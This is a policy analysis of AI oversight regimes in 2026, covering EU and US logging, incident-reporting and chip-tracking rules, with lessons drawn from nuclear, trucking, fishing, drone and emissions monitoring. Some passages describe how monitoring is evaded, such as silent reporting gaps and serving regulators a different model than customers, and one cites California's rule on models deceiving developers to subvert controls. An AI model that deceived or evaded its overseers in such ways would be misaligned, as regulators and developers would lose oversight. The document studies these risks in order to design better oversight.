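The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has detailed logging rules for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The Act uses "provider" for the company that develops such a system or sells it under its own name, and "deployer" for the organisation that uses it. If a company builds a recruitment tool on a Claude model, it is the tool's provider, and an employer using the tool is the deployer, or operator.

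Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and major changes to the system, and follow how it performs in use. The Act does not specify exactly what the logs must contain, except for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database was searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

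Article 12 does not require hash chains, signatures or storage outside the operator's control. Article 15 requires protection against unauthorised third parties, which covers a hacker but not the hospital's own management. A log that the hospital's administrators can edit could therefore satisfy both articles.

Providers and operators must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, require something different. Most of the logs will be with the provider if it hosts the system, or with the operator if the system runs on the operator's own machines. National authorities can obtain a provider's logs by making a reasoned request.

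The Act has no separate rule against switching logging off, but operators must follow the provider's instructions, which have to explain how to collect and store the logs where relevant. An operator that disabled logging would probably break that duty, and would soon lack the six months of records it should have. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the logging duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving an authority misleading information.

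None of these logging duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed them from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems such as recruitment tools. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028. Most systems already on the market when the duties take effect will be exempt until their designs change significantly.

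### Incident reports and the Commission's powers

The provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they happened. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
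- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider normally has 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. An operator that discovers a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. The provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause until it has informed the authority. This is the closest the Act comes to a ban on tampering, and it applies only after an incident. These duties apply only to systems classed as high-risk, so in practice they should take effect at the same time as the logging duties.

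The rules for general-purpose models, which other companies build on, have applied since August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission without undue delay. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through its programming interface or source code, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can again reach €15 million or 3% of turnover.

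None of this gives an authority a live feed. National authorities receive incident reports after the event, and logs when they ask for them. The Commission can test how a model behaves, but the tests don't show how a particular bank or ministry uses it. The Act also doesn't require operators to send a regular heartbeat signal, so an authority that hears nothing from an operator can't tell whether there were no incidents or the operator failed to report them.

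### State laws and the September accord

In the United States, states have led on incident reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform a suitable authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

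Large developers must also send the Office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. Like a very slow heartbeat signal, these summaries should arrive even if there has been no incident. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could check whether a developer had failed to report something,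 which an authority that only receives reports can't easily do.

These laws regulate the companies that develop advanced models. A bank that runs someone else's model does not have to report under them, so the state will hear about an incident at the bank only if the developer hears about it. Congress may add a federal duty. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting and override only state laws that are less strict. The defence bill that the House passed in July would set up a programme within the Defense Department for reporting AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The programme would cover AI in operation as well as in development, but the military would report incidents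 to its own department.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX have also made voluntary commitments to the federal government, in an accord signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards the auditors will apply. Companies face no penalty for leaving the accord, although one that falsely claimed in public to comply could face action for deceiving consumers.

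### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have a way to show that they have not been diverted to China or another prohibited destination. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on March 26, 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In June, Representative Huizenga proposed a revised version for the House defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026), and lawmakers circulated further revisions in November.

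On December 3, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach the Act to the final defence bill. Eastland's unnamed sources described the changes as minimal, but congressional leaders had not yet released the final text. The June version is therefore a good but uncertain guide to what may become law.

Under that version, the Commerce Department could accept any of these mechanisms:

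- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site
- periodic confirmations that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company or another one the department considers reliable, if an American company keeps continuous, secure control of the chips
- timed replies from the chip to a trusted landmark server
- any other method that shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

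The text calls the confirmations "attestations", but a company makes them, not a chip. The department can require different mechanisms in different regions and from different companies. A customer might therefore comply without any monitor on its chips. This is useful for isolated data centres, but it also means the Act would not necessarily produce any telemetry.

Nothing in the June text directs the department to require kill switches, geofencing (which disables a chip outside a permitted area) or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of an earlier version, describes this as an explicit ban. The wording is narrower: it limits what the Act can be read to order and leaves the department's other export-control powers intact. Under either reading, the Act would not mandate Petrie's expiring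 licences or a chip that destroys itself when someone opens its enclosure.

If the president signed the bill on December 31, 2026, the June text would set these deadlines:

| Time after enactment | Latest date | What the Commerce Department must do |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | July 29, 2027 | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | September 27, 2027 | Publish proposed regulations |
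| One year | December 31, 2027 | Issue the final rule and start requiring mechanisms |
| Two years | December 31, 2028 | Complete a first assessment of stronger mechanisms |

The department could then take up to two more years to require the stronger mechanisms, so they might not be mandatory until the end of 2030. It could also waive any requirement, with 30 days' notice to Congress, if it found that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness, conflicted with national security, and did not solve the problem of foreign competition.

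Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the original version of May 2025 allowed only 180 days for the first requirement. Rehman was writing about the March committee version, which also required the department to make companies report any chip whose location they couldn't confirm and any evidence of tampering. Under the June text, the final rule "may include" such a duty but doesn't have to. Without it, the owner of a fleet could find that someone had disabled the monitors and have no duty under the Act to tell anyone. The June text itself also doesn't forbid disabling a mechanism, so any ban would have to come from the department's regulations or from licence conditions.

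### Objections to the Act

Technology and semiconductor trade associations have objected that location checks are untested, arguing in a letter that they should first be "validated at a global deployment scale". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because nobody can test the checks at that scale without deploying them. It also cites working prototypes on H100 chips and NVIDIA's own description of the software as technically feasible. In November, NVIDIA decided to require Fleet Intelligence from foreign AI clouds, which makes it harder for the company to argue that tracking chips is infeasible. But the prototypes don't show how often compliant chips would fail the checks across a large fleet. A phased introduction would show this sooner than further study.

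The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises another objection, about security, and compares the Act with the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s and that let the authorities read protected communications. A researcher found a major flaw in the chip in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used it. The comparison is weak for timed location checks, which need neither access to a customer's data nor a secret means of decrypting it. But any new software that answers outside requests can have faults, and the June text addresses this risk by requiring the department to assess whether stronger mechanisms would introduce vulnerabilities.

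Rehman's main criticism is that the Act requires on-site audits to be "periodic" but not random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment beforehand. Commerce could require surprise visits in its regulations, since the June text doesn't rule them out. Inspectors could also check each chip's signed identity against sales records, which would be harder to prepare for than a count of the chips.

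The June text would allow the department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, and to make anyone in the supply chain provide the information. Rehman wants this to be compulsory, which would give auditors the complete list of chips that Fleet Intelligence lacks.

### The rule on remote access

Location checks don't show who is using a chip remotely. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, addressed this gap in an interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

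The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will give certain companies access to a large amount of computing power. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), counted across one data centre or several linked ones, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

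TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the values it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit values, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is therefore about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar estimate of 750. A data centre would need a licence to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese company, but not to rent 700. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those in online shops, are exempt.

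The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad, because a data centre needs a licence if it later starts serving such customers. Data centres already serving them above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Using remote access to train or supply models for these companies also requires a licence.

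BIS enforces this mainly through paperwork. A supplier has to ask whether the data centre's customers belong to companies in the restricted countries, and BIS expects it to keep records of the answers. The supplier must also tell the buyer when a licence would be needed. "Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve that warning sign before shipping, which can stop the sale. National authorities elsewhere may treat a missing report as a reason to investigate.

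The rule separately requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that buyers with American headquarters are excluded from this requirement if the exporter reports the transaction. These records show who owns the customer, but not what anyone computes.

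### Penalties and contracts in place of technical force

A law or contract works only if the owner expects to lose more than they gain by breaking its terms, whereas a chip that stops without a valid licence forces its owner to comply. The Chip Security Act and the remote-access rule rely on existing export-control penalties, which include civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction and up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations.

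Suppose a smuggler sells $10 million worth of chips at a profit of $5 million. The largest civil fine would usually be $20 million. If p is the chance that the authorities catch the smuggler and collect the money, the expected fine exceeds the profit only if

p × $20 million > $5 million

or p is above 25%. A large cloud company with assets in the United States might well face such odds. A shell company that dissolves after one shipment does not. Monitoring helps by raising the chance of detection, but doesn't make the fine any easier to collect.

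Export licences can set conditions before chips leave the country. The US government could require a buyer to keep a monitor running, report missed heartbeats and admit inspectors. It could then refuse future licences to a buyer that broke these terms. A supplier can use contracts in the same way, as NVIDIA does with Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that NVIDIA will also apply the remote-access rule worldwide. Contracts can be quicker to put in place than legislation, but the supplier decides whether to enforce them, and it earns money from the customers it would have to cut off.

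The government can go further by putting a company on its Entity List, which bars suppliers from sending it American technology without a licence. On November 23, 2026, it listed Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major NVIDIA customer, along with six other Southeast Asian firms. Megaspeed had been accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that Commerce agents had already spent months investigating Megaspeed when the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025, about a year before the listing. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure, but such a slow penalty gives a company plenty of time to use or move its chips.

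### Limits of jurisdiction

The EU's AI Act can apply to foreign companies, for example when they sell a system in the EU or people there use its output. But it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not give European inspectors access to a deployment like Claude Gov. The Chip Security Act would exclude chips inside the United States, and it could not make other countries fit monitors to chips they design and make without American technology.

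The remote-access rule covers American chips in foreign data centres. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the law allows this. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its rules, since the customer receives no chips or software. It had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one. According to TechRadar, NVIDIA says it supports legislation to authorise the new restrictions. Until Congress acts, a data centre that loses access to chips could challenge the rule in court.

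A foreign government may also forbid its companies from sending the required data abroad. The June version of the Chip Security Act directs the Commerce Department to allow for this in countries with strict privacy or data-location laws. Cooperation is more promising, and The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia will require its data centres to disclose chip imports and power use. If a government tolerates evasion, the United States can threaten import restrictions or further Entity List designations. Those threats do little to deter a state that already makes its own chips or doesn't expect to get American ones.

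The main duties stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Law or agreement | Duty | Recipient | Sanction | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Be able to log; keep logs for six months; report serious incidents | National authorities, which get logs on request | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for logging failures | December 2, 2027; August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products |
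| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Provide documents and access on request; report serious incidents for the most capable models | European Commission | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
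| New York RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | State regulator | Up to $1 million for a first violation | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | State authorities and auditors | Penalties under state law | Start of 2027 |
| September 2026 accord | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | The auditors | None | Signed September 29, 2026; auditors due by December 31 |
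| Remote-access rule | Obtain licences; check and record who owns customers | BIS | Export-control penalties | November 19, 2026 |
| Chip Security Act (June text) | Verify that nobody has diverted exported chips; report failures if Commerce requires it | Commerce Department | Export-control penalties | Not yet law; first requirement within a year of enactment |

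## Evidence from compulsory monitoring in other industries

Most requirements to monitor AI are too recent to have shown results, and few operators have yet had a strong reason to resist a monitor on their chips. Other industries have more experience with operators who have such a reason. The five systems below differ in what they measure, who receives the reports, and what happens when the reports stop.

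| System | What it measures | Who receives the data | What happens when it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Quantities and movements of nuclear material; whether seals are intact | IAEA | Inspectors investigate; the IAEA can report the state to the UN Security Council |
| US truck recorders | Engine hours, distance, location and the driver's working hours | The employer, and roadside inspectors on request | The driver keeps paper logs, and the employer has eight days to repair the device |
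| Ship tracking | A vessel's identity, position, speed and course | Nearby ships, coastal stations and satellites | Nothing automatic |
| Drone Remote ID | Identity and position of the drone, and the position of its pilot | Anyone within radio range | A drone with built-in Remote ID must not take off; one already flying must land as soon as practicable |
| Diesel emission tests | Pollutants in the exhaust during an official test | US and Californian regulators | Without a certificate, the manufacturer can't sell the model |

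### Seals and cameras in nuclear plants

Most countries declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, and inspectors check the declarations by measuring the material. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. If the seal on a container is intact and the recordings show nobody moving the container, inspectors can rely on their last measurement. They call this continuity of knowledge. In 2023, the IAEA verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 cameras and monitored 165 facilities by remote data transmission. Its inspectors still carried out 3,136 verifications in the field.

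The IAEA's cameras, electronic seals and unattended instruments worked in more than 99.9% of uses in the year to June 2025, according to its annual safeguards report. The agency credits backup components and regular preventive maintenance. In Ukraine, the equipment has helped the agency keep track of nuclear material at plants that inspectors had trouble reaching.

Outside instruments can therefore run reliably for years on a monitored party's premises, but AI might need far more of them. The IAEA's register lists about 55,600 items that cost €259 million, or roughly €4,700 each, though this average is only a rough guide because the register mixes cameras with computers and laboratory equipment. At that price, a million instruments, one per GPU, would cost €4.7 billion. If 0.1% of instruments failed at each use, the IAEA would have one or two failures each time it used all its cameras, while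 a recipient using a million instruments would have 1,000.

### What the IAEA lost in Iran

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted more monitoring than its basic safeguards agreement required. It stopped carrying out its side of the deal on February 23, 2021, nearly three years after the United States had withdrawn. The extra cameras kept running, but the recordings stayed in Iran under IAEA seal, and the agency could not view them. Inspectors were to review the recordings if Iran returned to the deal.

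Monitoring under this arrangement soon had a gap. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (June 9, 2022) describes a June 2021 incident at a workshop in Karaj that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The incident damaged some of the equipment and destroyed data. Iran let the agency install new cameras there in December, but nobody could be certain whether the workshop had made any parts in the meantime.

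On June 8, 2022, Iran announced by letter that the extra monitoring equipment would be removed. Over the next three days, inspectors took down 27 cameras, an enrichment monitor and a flow meter at a heavy-water plant. Around 40 other cameras stayed because the basic agreement covered them, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. Iran openly withdrew its permission, so it had no need to break a seal or fake a recording, and tamper evidence does not help against such a withdrawal.

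The IAEA said it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the cameras returned within three to four weeks, but they did not. In September, the IAEA reported that recovering that ability would now require Iran to hand over all its records. Inspectors would also need additional powers and would have to confirm that the sealed recordings were complete and accurate. Even then, "considerable challenges would remain" in confirming how many centrifuges and how much heavy water Iran had.

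Inspectors could still measure uranium because they had regular access to the enrichment plants, where they counted the rows of working centrifuges and verified the enriched product once it left the process. Three years after the cameras came down, the IAEA could still estimate that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, close to weapons grade. But it had permanently lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuges and their parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. It could not tell from the more than 20,000 centrifuges in the declared plants how many others Iran had made and stored elsewhere.

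Iran continued to produce enriched uranium after the cameras were removed, so the system failed open, in the sense used for chips. Iran estimated that it made 18.5 kg of uranium compound enriched to up to 60% between mid-May and late August 2022, a period that began before the removal and ended ten weeks after it.

The IAEA also needed access to keep track of the uranium itself. After Israel and then the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency withdrew its inspectors and Iran suspended cooperation. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported that in November 2026 the agency still could not verify where the 440.9 kg was or rule out that Iran had diverted it. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. Whether or not that is true, a state asked to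 report the locations of its AI data centres could fear that it was supplying a list of targets.

### Truck recorders changed what they measured

US truck drivers may work up to 14 hours a day and drive for up to 11 of them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020) cites an estimate that fatigued drivers are involved in up to 20% of bus and large-truck crashes. Drivers used to record their hours on paper, which made false entries easy. *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015), a rule from FMCSA, the federal trucking regulator, required most of them to switch to a recorder connected to the engine. The rule survived a court challenge over privacy and took effect in December 2017.

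The Department of Transportation predicted that the recorders would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year, according to Walton College's *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) tested the prediction with federal data, including records of about four million roadside inspections.

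Drivers did comply better after the rule took effect. MH&L News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* reports that the most serious violations of the driving limits soon fell by roughly 36%, and by more than 50% once the authorities enforced the rule strictly. The recorders were the same in both periods, so a good part of the improvement came from inspectors willing to penalise drivers.

Crashes did not fall at first after electronic logging devices became mandatory for truckers. Citations for speeding and other unsafe driving rose, and University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds* quotes Balthrop's explanation that drivers were trying to fit their routes into the hours allowed. Many earn more by covering more miles, so a strict limit on hours gives them a reason to hurry. The evidence that the rule initially failed to reduce crashes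 is stronger than the evidence that it increased them, since other things also affect crash numbers from year to year.

An AI regulator could easily repeat this mistake. If it counted only the operations used to train a model, for example, developers would have a reason to keep that count low and increase capability in other ways, such as letting the finished model compute for longer on each question. The reports would be accurate, but the risk might be no smaller. A regulator should therefore track the harm it wants to prevent as well as what the monitor records.

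Truck drivers continued to falsify logs after the switch from paper to electronic logging devices (ELDs). Overdrive's *ELD tampering in crosshairs for CVSA's annual Roadcheck blitz* reports that false logs were the second most-cited driver violation in 2025, and that some false entries come from drivers who misunderstand the rules. Citations are a poor measure of how common cheating is, because they also rise when inspectors check more closely.

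The makers of the recorders were a weak point, because they certify their own products and the agency can only remove a product from its register afterwards. CCJ's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* (2026) reports that the agency removed 12 in one day in May. Two of them shared an owner with a product at the centre of a court case, in which drivers at a fleet of 200 trucks swore that the recorder's supplier had routinely given them extra hours. Overdrive's *ELD registry cleanup* reports ten more removals that summer. Trucking companies have 60 days to replace a removed product, after which inspectors can take their drivers off the road.

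EU law gives manufacturers less freedom. National authorities must approve each type of recorder, known there as a tachograph, before anyone can sell it, and approved workshops must inspect each truck's tachograph at least every two years. Newer models can also signal possible tampering to inspectors as the truck drives past. The EU system costs more than self-certification, and it relies partly on the trustworthiness of the workshops, which depend on trucking companies for their income.

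Suppliers of AI monitors could face the same temptation as the American recorder makers. An operator chooses and pays for its monitoring software, and a supplier known for strict reporting may lose business to a lenient one. An independent party would therefore need to examine each product before operators could use it.

### Fishing vessels that go silent

The automatic identification system, or AIS, broadcasts a ship's identity and position every few seconds or minutes, but the crew can switch it off. Its designers wanted to prevent collisions. Researchers now use the signals, which satellites also pick up, to look for illegal fishing.

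Welch et al. (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, assembled the first global record of fishing vessels that deliberately stopped transmitting. They had to separate these cases from gaps caused by poor reception. They concluded that switching off hid up to 6% of the vessels' activity, or more than 4.9 million hours.

The gaps clustered just outside the national waters of Argentina and of West African countries, and in the northwest Pacific, all areas with a reputation for illegal fishing. That makes a silent vessel more suspicious there than elsewhere. But Global Fishing Watch, which worked on the study, notes that crews sometimes have legitimate reasons to switch off, such as hiding from pirates or keeping a good fishing ground from competitors. So the study's figures for how often crews went silent do not measure how often they broke the law.

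A data centre that failed to report for 6% of the year would leave 22 days unreported, and its operator could choose which days. With 10,000 chips, it could do about 5.3 million chip-hours of work in that time. Recipients of the reports should therefore look at when gaps occur and which operators have them, as well as the total. For example, a gap that starts shortly after a large delivery of chips deserves more attention than an equally long one during a regional power cut.

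Many governments also require fishing vessels to carry a separate tracker that reports directly to the authorities. The 6% figure covers only AIS, so it doesn't measure how often crews interfere with those trackers. AIS is closer to ordinary telemetry, because crews can in practice switch it off, often without penalty.

### Drones that must not take off

Under the US rule on drone identification, a drone with built-in Remote ID must test its broadcast before take-off and stay on the ground if the test fails, a requirement AI regulators might want to copy. The manufacturer must also make the function tamper-resistant. Owners of older drones can attach a separate broadcasting module instead. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began full enforcement in March 2024.

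Early compliance among manufacturers was poor. ASDNews (2024) published tests by SkySafe, which sells drone detection and so benefits from publicizing gaps. SkySafe judged only one of seven manufacturers, Skydio, fully ready. Three had defects of varying seriousness, and the other three did not comply at all. These grades can't tell us what share of all drones complied, because the seven manufacturers sold very different numbers of drones and the biggest seller, DJI, had only minor issues.

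Rupprecht Law's *Remote ID Compliance Research* reports a worse result for drones already in use. It found that 4,612 registered drones from DJI and three smaller makers, or 62% of those it counted, appeared not to comply. That implies a total of only about 7,460 drones, far fewer than all the DJI drones in the United States, and the three smaller makers specialise in agricultural drones, so the result can't be generalised to hobby or delivery drones. The law firm relied on registrations and manufacturers' declarations and did not test drones in flight.

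Better figures are hard to get because sensors that detect drones by their Remote ID signals can't count the drones that don't broadcast. Wallace, Rice and colleagues (2025) used such sensors to study drone traffic for the FAA in *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis*. According to McNabb (2025), the team recommended more sensors and either incentives or enforcement to raise compliance. A follow-up project, described in ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic*, found a significant share of flights above the altitude limits on the FAA's maps. Remote ID can thus expose pilots who identify themselves but break other rules, much as ordinary telemetry exposes careless operators.

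The broadcasts also help only if someone receives them, and a drone could comply while flying where nobody did. In 2024, commercial drone companies told GAO, Congress's auditor, that short-range broadcasts could not provide the live, networked data they needed for advanced flights. An app to let police look up a drone's owner was still in preparation.

The take-off check should transfer well to hosted AI, where the provider's server can refuse a request unless logging works. For hardware that operators own, the drone results suggest that regulators will face a mix of old and new equipment for years. A chip made before the requirement has no built-in check, and its owner has little reason to add one.

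### Volkswagen's cars under test

The other four systems monitor equipment in use, whereas diesel certification relied mainly on laboratory tests. Volkswagen exploited this with software that recognised an official test and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

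According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 of the cars were sold in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. New Atlas reported that the software affected roughly five million Volkswagen-brand cars worldwide, in addition to cars from the group's other brands. Regulators issued their first notice of violation in September 2015, so the cars had passed official tests for more than six years.

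Regulators found the software only after researchers at West Virginia University had measured the cars' exhaust on the road, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The cars performed far worse there than in the laboratory. The researchers needed only a few cars and portable instruments, because every car of a given model ran the same software.

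An AI provider could do something similar by serving the approved model to a regulator's test account and a different model to customers. Rerunning a random sample of real requests avoids this weakness. Outside researchers can also buy access to a hosted model and compare its outputs with the regulator's results. They can't do this when a company uses a model only internally or an army runs one on a classified network, so in those cases the recipient would have to secure its own access to samples from everyday use.

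### Few physical traces and many uses

The Iranian case suggests considering chips separately from the computations they run. Inspectors can count chips, as they can count centrifuges, and a purchase record or serial number may help them find a missing one. A finished computation leaves much less evidence. The electricity meter shows how much power the site used, but returning inspectors have no equivalent of a uranium stockpile to weigh. The only lasting product may be a trained model, which fits on a few storage drives and which the operator can copy and move within hours.

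Inspectors who know the number of chips can at least calculate the most that could have happened while they were away. Suppose a state stops monitoring at a site with 10,000 H100s for 12 weeks. At an H100's speed on 8-bit values, the upper limit over those 7.26 million seconds is

10,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 7.26 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations

The inspectors can rule out a training run above the limit on those chips, although they can't tell whether the site trained a smaller model or stood idle. The limit grows in proportion to the length of the gap, so they can use it to decide how long a gap to tolerate. The limit doesn't hold if the state had also brought in undeclared chips, just as the count of installed centrifuges could not account for those in hidden storage.

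What remains is also harder to interpret. Uranium enriched to 60% has few civilian uses, so finding it is itself a reason for concern. If one driver has kept a truck moving for 15 hours, the driver has broken the limit on driving time, whatever the truck was carrying. GPU activity alone doesn't show that an operator has done anything wrong, and finding out what the GPUs are doing exposes far more of the operator's business than a truck's mileage or a seal on a container does.

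## What monitoring costs operators in privacy and security

Records detailed enough to show what chips are computing can also expose an operator's customers and trade secrets. The reporting system gives attackers a new way into the operator's machines, and whoever receives the records gains power over the operator. Because of these risks, even companies with nothing illegal to hide may resist monitoring.

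### What records without content reveal

Prompts and outputs expose the most, but records that leave out all content can still give a lot away.

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, for example, collects power use and how busy each GPU is. Suppose its records show 20,000 GPUs running for 60 days, each averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The total is

20,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations

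A competitor with these records could roughly estimate the capabilities of the model being trained and use the end of the training run to guess when the model might go on sale. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund acknowledges that power patterns could reveal training schedules, though its point is that a chip's location is harmless by comparison.

Usage records also reveal who an operator's clients are and when they are busy. If a bank and a law firm that specialises in takeovers both triple their use of a model in the same week, someone with access to both sets of records might guess that a deal is coming. At a military data centre, a sudden rise in activity could reveal an operation before it starts.

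### A new route for attackers

A monitoring program has to run on the operator's machines, connect to the outside and accept updates, and attackers can exploit all three. SolarWinds, an American software company, sold a program for monitoring computer networks. In 2020, attackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in the program's updates, which up to 18,000 customers installed.

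Monitoring software can also do damage by accident. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines with a faulty update to its intrusion-detection software. The software had no kill switch, but it ran so deep in the operating system that the mistake had much the same effect as one. An outside power meter can't cause such a crash because it doesn't run on the operator's machines.

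The recipient's database is another target. A thief who broke into a regulator's register could learn about every company's chips, instead of only the chips of one cloud company they had broken into.

### Power for the recipient

A recipient can also use reports for purposes the operator never agreed to. A chipmaker could consult them when deciding who gets scarce chips. A provider could study which of its customers' products were succeeding and build its own versions. Contracts can forbid this, but the operator would find it as hard to check the recipient's compliance as the recipient finds it to check the operator's. An independent record of who looked at the reports would help the operator check.

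### The dispute over NVIDIA's chips

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip designed to comply with US export rules on sales to China. Fortune (2025) reported that the CAC demanded documents and an explanation of the risk that someone could track the chips or turn them off remotely. The CAC's stated grounds were that American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips and that American AI experts had reportedly revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature (quoted in TRT World, 2025).

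In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA denied having any backdoors and argued that a built-in switch would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. It said the Clipper chip had shown this danger, and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. But NVIDIA supported monitoring software that works with the customer's knowledge and consent, and said that optional features under the user's control are not hardware backdoors.

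Advocates of location checks have answered NVIDIA's charge that the checks would create a backdoor or kill switch. The Action Fund points out that timing a chip's replies shows roughly where it is, without reading the chip's work or being able to slow or stop it. This is a good answer, but the Action Fund also says the chip's owner would control the software, as with the optional tools that NVIDIA defended, and a smuggler would switch it off.

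In November 2026, NVIDIA made its previously optional Fleet Intelligence monitoring a requirement for foreign AI cloud companies. It had little business left to lose in China by then, since its revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres was near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The requirement makes foreign companies' location records available to American officials, but it doesn't add a kill switch.

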